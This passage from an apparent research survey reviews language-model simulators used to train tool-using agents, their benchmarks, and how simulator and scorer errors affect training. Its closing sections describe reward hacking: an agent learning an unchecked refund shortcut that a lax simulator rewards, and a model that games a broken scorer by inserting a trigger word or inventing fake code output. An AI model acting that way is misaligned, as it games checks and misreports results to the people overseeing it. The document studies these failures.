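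Wu and colleagues write that their model rivals GPT-4 overall, though they acknowledge that it falls short on steps that change the state. The overall score overstates how well the model simulates. Judging by the three columns, about 59% of the test steps change nothing, so a program that always copied the old state would have scored about 59% without simulating anything. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on the steps that change nothing.

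The same training also helped the model predict which elements of a web page a click would change. Its F1 score rose from 49.9% after imitation to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. The test counted a changed element as correct only if it matched the real one exactly, but it left out long pages, which are probably harder.

### A correct reply and a wrong record

*EnvSimBench* separates the reply the agent sees from the state the environment should keep. Its 400 samples come from 167 environments written in code. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent, and the code recorded the state before and after each tool call. The simulator receives the state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It writes the tool's reply and a list of changes, which a program applies to the old state.

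The benchmark then measures Feedback Match, the share of replies identical to the real one, and Config Match, the share of predictions that lead to exactly the right new state. A prediction with four correct changes and one missing change gets no credit for Config Match.

On the 100 samples where nothing should change, all seven models got the state right 99% or 100% of the time. On the other 300, where something should change, their accuracy ranged from 10.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23.0% (Qwen3.5-397B). The team later built a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes from zero to twelve, and found much the same pattern.

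| Changes to the state | Samples in original set | State correct, original set | State correct, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

The ranges run from the worst model to the best. They also show why the headline figure of 10% to 23% depends on which samples the team chose. Two thirds of the 300 samples have three to six changes, which may be more than a typical tool call makes. But cancelling an order could easily involve four: a new status, a recorded reason, a refund entry and a higher gift card balance.

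The drop, which the paper calls a "state-change cliff", depends on more than the number of changes. One call blocks ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and all six models in the paper's analysis of that call simulated it correctly because the ten changes follow one pattern. A call that verifies a one-time password makes only five changes, but they involve three different records, and every model failed.

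The replies were correct much more often than the states. On samples with changes, GLM-5's reply was correct 81.7% of the time and its state 21.3% of the time. On samples with exactly five changes, the figures were 90% and 2%. If the simulator replies "order cancelled" but fails to refund the gift card, neither the agent reading that reply nor a judge reading only the conversation can tell.

According to the paper's main text, when an update with three or more changes went wrong, the reply was still correct 50% to 64% of the time for four of the models. The shares calculated from its detailed tables are higher. For updates with three to six changes, they are 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 79% for GLM-5. With larger updates included, all four are still at least 60%.

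Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had much lower shares, mainly because they often returned a bare message such as "Security not found" where the real tool wraps the message in JSON. The paper suggests that this could make them safer because their errors are more visible, but that seems doubtful. Developers could see the mismatch only by comparing the message with the correct reply, which they usually don't have if they need a simulator, and an agent would understand the bare message.

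### How much of this is the test's fault?

The main runs switched off the models' reasoning, although reasoning seems likely to help with a task that amounts to running code by hand. The appendix repeats the test with reasoning on, and state accuracy on samples with changes was still only 19.0% to 24.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10.0% to 19.0%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%.

It is a little suspicious that the results of seven different models are so close together. One possible reason is that some samples have no predictable answer. The password call records the time it runs, which the prompt doesn't give. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields and got four of the values right, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so the prediction counted as a failure. The task marked as "in progress" has the same problem, because completing it also records a time.

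For the six models covered in the appendix, the correct answer contained an unpredictable value, either a clock time or a generated key, in 23% to 28% of failed updates with three or more changes. Even if that value were the only mistake in all of these cases, correcting for it would raise state accuracy on updates of this size from between 8% and 19% to between 30% and 42%, so the models would still get most of them wrong. The true correction must be smaller, because six of the seven models missed at least one other field in the password example.

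The simulator itself clearly caused many of the remaining errors. In failed updates that should have created something new, such as a log entry for returned equipment, the models left out the addition in 68% to 79% of cases. In the equipment example, four models also gave the equipment the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the code. They seem to have reproduced what such systems usually do, even though they had been given the code.

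*EnvSimBench* is also easier than ordinary simulation because it gives the simulator the tool's code and the full state. Few other simulators receive both, so they may well invent details more often. The benchmark is harder in that the simulator must list every change exactly, which few others have to do. A simulator that writes only replies can omit a log entry without consequence if the agent never reads the log.

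The results are for models that were current in spring 2026. Developers have released stronger ones since, so the exact percentages are probably out of date for the best simulators. The difference between how well models write replies and how well they track state is less likely to have disappeared, because training a model to write convincing text doesn't by itself teach it to update five records correctly.

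### A small model trained to simulate

The same team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. Across all 400 samples, it got 45.3% of states right, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning and 43.5% for the best with reasoning. It got 79.5% of replies right, below the best large model without reasoning (80.5%) and with it (84.0%).

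The small model's advantage is mostly on small updates. With one change, it scored 80%, compared with 72% for the best large model without reasoning, and with four changes it scored 40%, compared with 30%. With five changes it scored 2%, like almost every other model, and with seven or more it scored 12%, compared with GLM-5's 28%. The small model is cheap and good at simple updates, which may be enough for many tools.

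The simulator's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. A version trained only on successful calls that changed something got more states right overall, at 47.5%, but none of its replies were correct when a call failed or changed nothing. An agent trained with that simulator would receive reports of successes that never happened. Adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered state accuracy from 35.0% to 30.3% in a comparison with about 5,000 examples.

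The team also put the small model into a system that generates environments and keeps those that pass a quality check. When the small model replaced several large ones, 204 environments passed, up from 191, and costs fell by over 90%. The 13 extra environments are weak evidence of quality because, as the team acknowledges, the quality check and the model's training data overlap, which makes the evaluation partly circular.

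### Comparing predictions with real responses

AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team published alongside its simulator, avoids some of these problems. It has 2,170 samples from the seven kinds of environment the simulator covers. Each sample pairs a recorded history and action with the real environment's response. The samples come from strong agents working on established benchmarks, so they test how well a simulator responds to competent agents. An untrained agent's odder requests could be harder to simulate.

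A judge, GPT-5.2, compares each simulated response with the real one and scores it on the five dimensions that the team also used in training:

- **Format:** does it follow the environment's conventions, such as a valid JSON structure?
- **Factuality:** are the file contents, search results and other stated facts correct?
- **Consistency:** does it agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- **Realism:** does it behave like the real environment, with plausible values?
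- **Quality:** is it complete without being too long?

As in training, details that nobody could predict, such as the time, only have to be plausible, so a simulator isn't unfairly marked wrong for failing to guess them.

The larger Qwen simulator had the best average score, 58.71 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. That score corresponds to a middling mark of about three out of five, not to 59% of responses being correct. It also depends on the judge, GPT-5.2, which was the strictest of the three that the team compared. The rankings depend less on the judge, since all three put the simulators in nearly the same order.

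All three also gave factuality the lowest marks. During reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen simulator's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of five, the largest relative improvement of any dimension, but it was still the lowest score at the end.

The team wrote a second set of tests that rely mainly on programs and use a judge only to filter out wrong answers that the programs might accept. One group of these tests checks whether a simulator remembers earlier changes, for example by having the agent write a file and read it again later. Of the tests here, this group comes closest to measuring state drift directly. The table gives the best simulator score in each environment.

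| Environment | Judge's score, out of 100 | Correct on tests of earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 70.20 | 60.9% |
| Tools | 70.10 | 88.0% |
| Software projects | 68.49 | 61.9% |
| Android phone | 61.74 | 83.9% |
| Terminal | 59.18 | 56.1% |
| Web pages | 54.66 | 85.2% |
| Search | 37.82 | 80.9% |

Search has by far the lowest judge's score, although simulators can stay fairly consistent with earlier results. The conversation doesn't show what a search engine would return today, so a simulator has to rely on what it learned in training and invent the rest. A terminal's behaviour, by contrast, is well documented, but the effects of earlier commands accumulate, and even the best simulator failed 44% of the tests that depended on them.

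Simulators were better at reproducing failures in a terminal. GPT-5.4 gave an appropriate error for 88.7% of the commands that had failed in the real terminal, such as an attempt to delete a file that didn't exist. This is encouraging because simulators in other studies have often accepted impossible actions. But in software projects, no simulator did better than 65.4%.

These tests also cast some doubt on which model ranks first. The Qwen team's simulator may have learned to produce responses that such judges score highly, because its training rewarded the same five dimensions. On the tests that rely on programs, GPT-5.4 led with an average of 72.9%. The larger Qwen simulator scored 67.1%, fourth in the results table, although the accompanying text puts it second. Training still clearly helped, because the same model scored 60.0% without it.

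Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.59 on the main benchmark, slightly below the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.80. It improved at simulating search but did much worse at simulating tools, which suggests that getting better at using tools doesn't necessarily make a model better at imitating them.

### From one step to ten

Nearly all of these tests start each prediction from a true state or history. In training, a simulator works from its own earlier responses, and a task may take ten or twenty steps. If each response is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that n responses in a row are all correct is

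P = pⁿ

At 90% accuracy per step, a simulator gets ten steps all correct about 35% of the time, and twenty steps about 12% of the time. It would need 96.6% accuracy to have a 50% chance of getting all twenty right. Wang, Todd and colleagues did the same calculation with GPT-4's accuracy of 59.9% and got less than 1% for ten steps.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) states this assumption, giving the chance of at least one error "under stepwise independence". Real errors aren't independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 35%.

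At the same average accuracy, more runs are free of errors if the errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a simulator gets every step right in half of its tasks and 80% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, and about 55% of ten-step runs contain no error, compared with about 35% if each step had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. In the extreme case, where one run in ten is wrong at every step and the others are perfect, 90% of runs are error-free.

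If every task contains a hard step, fewer runs are free of simulator errors than the simulator's average accuracy suggests. An agent that cancels an order might make nine lookups and one update. If the simulator is always right about the lookups and right about the update 23% of the time, as the best model was in *EnvSimBench*, its average accuracy is 92.3%. Raising that average to the tenth power predicts that 45% of runs contain no error, but the true figure is 23%. This case seems closer to real use, since tasks worth training on usually involve changing something.

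One wrong response can also lead the simulator to make further errors. Because this happens only after a first mistake, it doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, but it does affect how bad the rest of the run becomes. Tests of single steps can't measure this effect. Li, Wang and colleagues cite experiments with agents that operate computers, in which models could identify the next state fairly reliably but did much worse on whole procedures.

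In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted a false fact in a simulator's record of the state to test whether errors persist. The false fact persisted when the simulator predicted one step at a time and read its own output before each new step. The effect faded when the simulator received all the coming actions at once and predicted every change in a single response. Predicting everything at once works for comparing plans that an agent has already written, but not when the agent needs to see each response before choosing its next action, as in most training.

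The form of the simulator's memory also affects its accuracy. A simulator that rereads the whole conversation also rereads every mistake in it. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, carrying forward only a compact summary of the state limits how far errors build up. But a summary can leave out a fact that becomes important later, such as that the shopper paid by gift card.

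A run that contains an error can still be useful. A wrong delivery date, for example, does no harm if the agent never relies on it. But a single error can spoil almost every run if the simulator makes it each time, as probably happened when the plainly prompted simulator in Trace2Env's household game accepted the verb "put". A simulator with many scattered errors could therefore be better for training agents than one with a single error that every successful run depends on.

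## Do agents trained in simulation improve in real environments?

Agents trained on simulated responses usually improve in environments that don't involve the simulator. The size of the improvement varies widely between studies, and the "real" environment is nearly always an executable copy of a service rather than the service itself.

A gain can also come from practice, in which the agent tries actions and learns from the simulated responses what works, or from imitating a stronger model that wrote the training data. Imitation requires a model that can already do the task, and it might work even if the simulated tools contributed nothing to the learning. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which the agent had no stronger model to copy.

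### From 5,000 conversations to 90,000

Li, Inan and colleagues tested two methods under the name Simia. The first, Simia-SFT, uses a small set of existing trajectories, called seeds, to generate a larger set for an agent to imitate. For τ²-bench, the seeds were about 5,000 airline and retail conversations from an earlier project, APIGen-MT, which had used an executable environment. A language model first discards seeds with unfinished tasks, faulty reasoning or the wrong format. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one seed, the business's rules and the list of tools, and writes a complete new conversation in a single pass. Ordinary code repairs broken JSON and removes conversations that call tools that don't exist. The process produced 90,000 trajectories.

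The second method, Simia-RL, continues training with reinforcement learning, using o4-mini to simulate the customer and the tools and to act as the judge. The prompt for o4-mini includes a finished conversation that it can take facts from.

The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on τ²-bench.

| Training | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
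| None | 16.0% | 31.6% | 23.8% |
| Imitation of the 5,000 seeds | 22.7% | 48.7% | 35.7% |
| Imitation of simulated trajectories | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.3% |
| The same, then simulated reinforcement learning | 49.0% | 52.9% | 51.0% |

The seeds alone gave nearly half of the total improvement and most of the improvement on retail tasks. Simulated reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points, or about one more task in each domain (50 airline and 114 retail tasks).

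Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from Simia-SFT, which trains the agent to imitate GPT-5 or o4-mini. The agent learns to reproduce only the messages, reasoning and tool calls that these models wrote for its side of the conversation. The invented tool responses serve only as context. GPT-5 and o4-mini score 67.6% and 63.2% on these tasks, so the agent had plenty to learn from them.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the training data. When Li, Inan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 trajectories written by GPT-5, it completed 30% of airline tasks and 40.2% of retail tasks. When they trained it on 15,000 trajectories written by o4-mini, it completed 20% and 28.7%. GPT-5 may have written better actions for the agent, more believable tool responses, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because a single model wrote every part of each trajectory.

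They also compared training on equal numbers of simulated and real trajectories. The simulated ones worked better for τ²-bench and about as well for office and web tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues cite another project in which 1,000 simulated trajectories were as useful as 1,000 real ones. Simulated responses apparently do little harm when an agent learns only by imitation, although the two sets in Simia's comparison may also have differed in which models wrote the agent's moves.

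### Two retests

Two teams with competing methods later tested agents trained with Simia: Xu, Yao and colleagues in *EnvACE* (2026) and Tang, Huang and colleagues in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026). The table gives the average of the airline and retail scores.

| Tested by | Qwen3-8B, untrained | After Simia |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Inan and colleagues | 23.8% | 51.0% |
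| Xu and colleagues | 34.6% | 50.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 33.5% | 36.5% |

The untrained model did about ten points better in both retests than in the original paper, so Simia's gain may be closer to 16 points than to 27. The gain in the third row is even smaller, though the trained agents may not have been identical. A different simulated customer could explain some of the disagreement, since changing the customer can change an agent's score by nine points.

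In both retests, the agent had also become much worse at other tasks. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool use in many domains, its success rate fell from 42.1% to 1.5% in one retest and from 39.9% to 2.0% in the other. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, if the agent often failed to produce a call that the test could read. That would also explain why it improved from 79.6% to 86.5% on BFCL requests where the right response is to call no tool. Still, practice with simulated airlines and shops didn't make it better at using tools in general.

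### Practice with o4-mini

Li, Inan and colleagues tested practice more fairly on OfficeBench by training the same agent in both the real and the simulated environment. The tasks involve software such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitated simulated trajectories, then practised on tasks that need one application. They tested it on tasks that need two or three.

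| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, training in simulation worked better than training in the environment it replaced, though the lead is small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the agent trained in simulation completed about two more tasks in the first set and three more in the second.

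Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that simulated responses were more consistent than those of a noisy real environment. The example in the Simia paper points to a different reason. Whenever a calendar entry failed, the real software returned the same short error message, which was consistent but not very helpful. The simulator explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then corrected it.

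If that is typical, o4-mini partly taught the agent as well as simulating its environment. It is much better at these tasks than the agent, and its error messages can contain information that helps the agent solve them. It also supplied the agent's reward, so even reinforcement learning, where the agent makes all its own attempts, doesn't completely rule out learning from a stronger model. The simulator also had an advantage on OfficeBench, where its prompt has a field for the task's own test data, so it didn't have to invent everything in the files.

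### Practice without a stronger model

TRUSTEE, by Tang and colleagues, comes closer to training agents through practice alone. It needs only a list of tool descriptions and Qwen3-8B, a language model that is free to download. For each task, the model receives up to ten tools and generates a user, a goal, a first message and the expected tool calls. It then simulates the user and the tools while the agent works, judges the attempt and assigns a reward of −1, 0 or 1.

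Task difficulty starts low and rises by three steps, on a scale of about 100, whenever the agent's average reward in a batch exceeds 0.5. It falls by three steps when the average is below 0. Harder tasks have more tools, longer conversations, users with less expertise, vaguer instructions and stricter judging.

In one experiment, the agent was also Qwen3-8B, so it trained against a copy of its starting model. Its success rate on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. It rose by about two points each on BFCL's two sets of single-turn tasks and the three domains of τ²-bench. The τ²-bench gains are six more tasks out of 278, which could easily be chance, but the multi-turn gain is about 52 tasks out of 800.

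Tang and colleagues describe an agent's improvement as a sum:

ΔJ = G_transfer + G_structure

The first term is the agent's gain from the simulating model being stronger, and the second is its gain from the way the training is set up. When the agent and the simulator are the same model, the paper takes the first term to be about zero. It attributes the second to the simulator knowing the user's goal and the expected tool calls, which the agent doesn't, and to checking an attempt being easier than producing one. This explanation seems right, and it means an agent can learn from simulated practice without a stronger teacher.

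The results depend on the training set-up, however. With the difficulty fixed at its highest level throughout, the multi-turn score was only 41.5%. Fixing just the number of tools at its maximum gave a score of 27.4%, well below that of the untrained model.

The simulated judge agreed with a rule-based check on 87% of 410 attempts, most of which had known outcomes. But 28% of the attempts it accepted were wrong according to the check. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because when Tang and colleagues read 20 attempts that the check had rejected, half were correct.

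The paper's largest gains come from a different agent, Qwen3-8B-Base, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. Its scores on the single-turn tasks rose from 8.4% to 83.9% and from 4.7% to 72.5%, but its score on τ²-bench's retail tasks barely changed, from 4.4% to 5.3%. It probably learned mostly how to write a valid tool call. The simulator was also the finished version of the same model, which could already write tool calls well.

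### An agent that writes its own responses

The agent in Xu and colleagues' system, EnvACE, goes a step further and simulates its own tools. It writes a tool call, then switches roles and writes the response, then continues as the agent. Each attempt gets one reward, which applies to everything the model wrote in either role. Training compares the reward R with a separate average μ for each role:

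A = R − μ_role

The better an attempt did relative to that average, the more training reinforces both its calls and its responses. A judge with 30 billion parameters assigns the reward, so the agent still gets some help from a larger model.

Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-bench rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, compared with 31.2% with ordinary GRPO. Its BFCL score rose slightly, from 44.0% to 46.0%, and its score for choosing the right tools on financial tasks rose from 41.2 to 46.8.

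Xu and colleagues argue that the agent improves because predicting responses teaches it how tools behave, which helps it choose actions. They tested this by giving the two roles to separate models, so that nothing learned in one role could help the other. The agent still reached 35.5%, so sharing one model accounts for only 1.2 points of the shared model's 5.5-point lead over ordinary GRPO. The rest must come from something else in the training.

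Results for the other model sizes are mixed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 10.4% to 15.3% on τ²-bench, but one with four billion improved only from 27.9% to 28.5%, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3% to 29.6%. Rewarding simulated responses for task success rather than accuracy is also risky, because the simulator may learn to write responses that make the task easier. The largest agent's gains suggest that any such responses didn't ruin its training.

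After training, the agent can also rehearse a task in simulation before it uses the real tools. With two rehearsals, its average score on τ²-bench and BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 36.7% to 40.9%. But this experiment made the agent's choices more random than in the main tests, where it averaged 41.0% without rehearsal. Rehearsal may therefore only have made up for the extra randomness.

### Simulated practice before real practice

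A developer with some access to a real environment can use simulation for early training. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system called DreamGym.

The first is the simulator, or "experience model". It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons about an action's effect, then predicts what the agent will see next and whether the task is complete. It works with simplified text, such as a plain list of the products on a web page.

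The second is a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Before each prediction, the simulator receives the task, the history and the most similar steps from the buffer. The buffer starts with real trajectories, and simulated ones are added during training, so it includes steps like those the agent is currently taking. If the simulator makes a mistake, that step can presumably be retrieved later as an example.

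The third is a curriculum that picks tasks of the right difficulty. For each task, it calculates how much the reward r varies over n attempts, where r̄ is the average reward:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

If the agent always succeeds or always fails, V is zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the task under GRPO anyway. V is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. For the cancellation task, with three successes in eight attempts, V is about 0.23. The simulator writes new variations of the tasks with high V.

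Chen and colleagues tested agents on WebShop (a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products), ALFWorld (a household game) and WebArena-Lite (165 tasks). The table shows success rates averaged over three agents with three to eight billion parameters. A step is one action and its result. The reinforcement learning uses GRPO.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20,000 real steps | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
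| Reinforcement learning, 80,000 real steps | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, simulated only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulated first, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training in simulation alone matched real training on WebShop, but on ALFWorld it scored more than five points lower and did no better than imitation. Combining simulated and real training did best on both tests, with a sixteenth of the real steps. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, another reinforcement learning method. Across both methods, the combination beat real training in nine of twelve comparisons on these two tests and was slightly behind in the other three.

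The paper lists the simulated training as using no real data, but this is true only of the agent's own practice. The simulator had learned from 3,600 to 5,200 real trajectories per environment, or very roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps. This matters less if the trajectories already exist, and the simulator was useful with fewer. Agents trained in a simulator that had learned from 10,000 real steps exceeded 50% on WebShop. However, some of the trajectories came from the best agents on the public WebArena leaderboard, and a stronger model wrote the reasoning the simulator learned from. The agent may have learned from these models indirectly, through the simulator's responses and rewards.

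The WebArena-Lite result looks like the strongest case for simulation, but the comparison is uneven. Chen and colleagues could run only four copies of the websites at a time, some real attempts failed to execute, and the benchmark's own scoring was sometimes wrong. The real training also had no curriculum. When they removed the curriculum from DreamGym, success fell from 13.3% to 7.3%. The first figure matches the smallest agent's score with GRPO, and that agent also scored 7.3% after real training, so the curriculum may account for the whole advantage. (The paper's text puts success above 30%, but its own results for simulated training range from 9.1% to 14.5%.)

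### A guarantee that guarantees little

Chen and colleagues also prove that training in simulation can improve an agent in the real environment if the simulator is accurate enough. In simplified form, the real improvement is at least

G − T − 2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

G is the improvement in simulation, and T is a penalty that grows with how much each update changes the agent. R_max is the largest possible reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in predicting the reward, and ε_P is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next.

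The formula includes the errors that matter, but its guarantee is useful only when they are extremely small. Suppose γ is 0.9, the largest reward is 1, the simulator's rewards are perfect and ε_P is 0.01. The last term is then 3.6, but an agent can't earn more than 1 on a task, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any outcome.

ε_P is also a worst-case measure. If a simulator always accepts one command that the real environment always rejects, as probably happened with "put" in the plainly prompted version of ALFWorld, then ε_P is 1, however accurate the simulator is otherwise. DreamGym's agents improved anyway, so the result must depend on which errors the agent encounters in training, which the proof doesn't cover.

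### 4,000 simulated workplaces

*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides the clearest evidence that a simulator's quality matters. The Qwen team wanted to train an agent for OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which agents do everyday digital work such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The team had not trained its simulator on OpenClaw.

The team took a small number of real trajectories and extracted the user's request and the starting state from each, such as the installed applications and the contents of folders. It varied these requests and states to make 4,000 simulated environments, and wrote a checklist for calculating the reward for each task. It then trained an agent with 35 billion parameters in these environments, with up to 50 turns per task. The team repeated the training with a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator.

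| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8 on the team's benchmark for simulators, and the trained simulator scored 58.7. That difference was apparently enough for the agent to improve clearly with the trained simulator but hardly at all with Qwen3.6-Plus. Imitating a stronger model is also less likely to explain the improvement here than in Simia, because neither simulator wrote the agent's moves, and practising with Qwen3.6-Plus barely helped even though it is a capable model.

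This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' argument that a simulator's responses only need to be reasonable and consistent. They say a simulated weather service can give the wrong temperature for Seattle as long as the agent learns to ask for the right city and date. Both views may be right for their own tasks. TRUSTEE's agent takes at most six turns, and many of its tools only look things up. A simulator has many more chances to give inconsistent responses over 50 turns of moving files and answering email.

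### What responded during the test

Even the tests of the OpenClaw agent don't use live services. *Claw-Eval* (2026) starts a new container, an isolated computing environment, for each task. Mock services written in code stand in for email, scheduling and customer records, and each one logs every request it receives. If the agent tells the user it sent an email, that claim can be checked against the log.

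*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates similar environments, argues that mock services are an adequate substitute for real ones because they have the same commands, arguments and response formats, which determine the skills an agent needs. The two remaining differences it lists are that real services change over time and have more complicated logins. The argument is convincing for making correct calls, but less so for tasks that depend on other people, because an email sent to a mock service never gets a reply from a colleague asking something the agent didn't expect.

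The results can be sorted by what responded to the agent in the final test:

| What responded in the test | Test | Success before and after training with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Code | OfficeBench, two applications | 57.8% to 64.7% (Li, Inan and colleagues) |
| Code | BFCL, multi-turn | 39.9% to 46.4% (Tang and colleagues) |
| Code, including mock services | Claw-Eval | 65.4 to 69.7 (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) |
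| Code for the tools, a model for the customer | τ²-bench, airline and retail | 23.8% to 51.0% (Li, Inan and colleagues) |
| Code for the tools, a model for the customer | τ²-bench, all three domains | 30.0% to 36.7% (Xu and colleagues) |
| A live search engine | Seven sets of questions | 8.8% to between 30.5% and 34.5% (ZeroSearch) |

DreamGym's three tests and the WebArena tasks that WebWorld's agents attempted also ran on code. Of these projects, only ZeroSearch clearly had its agents use a live service. That service was a search engine, which is unusually safe to test on because a bad query does no damage.

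In the τ²-bench rows, the customer is still a language model. Simia's agent practised with o4-mini as the customer and was tested with a different model, GPT-4.1, but both are probably more cooperative than people. An agent that learns to rely on this cooperation will improve on τ²-bench without necessarily improving with people. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that gains measured with simulated users may reflect a better fit to the evaluator. They mention one exception, UserRL, which trained agents with simulated users and confirmed the results with real ones.

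Results on the telecom tasks, which depend most on the customer, give some reason for caution, because neither training method made the agent better at guiding even a simulated customer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B completed 20.8% of these tasks without training, 17.3% after EnvACE and 15.1% after Simia.

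## How do simulator errors change what an agent learns?

Many simulator errors must do little harm, because most agents trained in simulation improved even though their simulators were often wrong. An error is dangerous when it makes a bad method score higher than a good one, because training then teaches the agent the bad method.

### A refund without a check

Suppose an agent has two ways of handling refund requests. With the sound method, it looks up the order, checks it against the shop's rules and only then issues the refund. This method succeeds 60% of the time in both the real shop and the simulator. With the shortcut, the agent issues the refund straight away. The real shop rejects most unchecked refunds, so the shortcut succeeds only 20% of the time there. The simulator approves refunds without checking, so the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time in simulation.

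If the agent starts by taking the shortcut in one attempt out of ten, it succeeds 63% of the time in simulation and 56% in the real shop, so the simulator looks quite accurate. But reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average. Attempts that use the shortcut earn 0.27 more reward than average and attempts that use the sound method earn 0.03 less, so the shortcut becomes more common with each update. Eventually the agent uses only the shortcut and succeeds 90% of the time in simulation but 20% in the real shop.

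The simulator's error rate rose during training, even though the simulator stayed the same, because the agent's attempts changed. If the simulator's only fault is approving refunds that should fail, it wrongly rewards 7% of attempts at the start of training and 70% at the end. A developer who tested it before training would have measured 93% accuracy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Let J be the expected reward of a policy, the field's word for a way of choosing actions. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

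J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_sim(B) > J_sim(A)

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists if the agent has a wide enough range of policies. The exceptions are simulators that rank every policy exactly as reality does, and trivial cases in which every policy earns the same reward. The result is less of a practical concern because the two policies may differ by a tiny amount and training may never find them. The paper also defines a more relaxed version of exploitation and derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before this kind of exploitation becomes possible.

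### Random errors mostly slow learning

Now suppose the simulated shop checks refunds properly, but the judge makes random mistakes. It approves a fraction a of the failed attempts and rejects a fraction b of the successful ones. A method that really succeeds with probability p then earns a reward with probability

a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are both 0.1, the sound method earns a reward 58% of the time and the shortcut 26%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 32, so the agent needs more attempts to learn that the sound method is better. The shortcut would earn rewards more often only if a and b added up to more than 1.

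Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring in reinforcement learning. In one of these studies, the scorer reversed its verdicts on 40% of a model's maths questions throughout training. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the scorer was always right.

Random errors can do lasting damage. A different model in the same study collapsed when the scorer reversed 30% of its verdicts, although the formula predicts only slower learning. The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed within a group of attempts. In another study, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the model's best score within 2 points of normal, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors that only slow learning can also cause a permanent loss, because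 training may end before the model catches up.

### Errors that an agent can trigger

The results are much worse when the error depends on something the agent does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately broke the program that scored the answers. In one experiment, the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and kept reasoning more or less correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct scorer.

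When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model began writing Python-like code instead of just inserting the word into its usual answers. After the code, it added a block of "output" with a made-up result, as if it had run the code.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the model produces a trigger before training, and by whether the answers containing it are better or worse than average. A common trigger leads to collapse if it goes with bad answers and to a plateau if it goes with good ones. A rare trigger that goes with bad answers tends to die out before the model can exploit it. In the refund example, the agent already takes the shortcut in a tenth of its attempts, and those attempts actually succeed 20% of the time, compared with an average of 56%, so training should lead to collapse.

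The number of errors the scorer made was a poor predictor of how well the model turned out. When the scorer accepted any answer close to the right one, training plateaued. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the scorer made fewer mistakes at the start but the model ended up worse, apparently because this scoring pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

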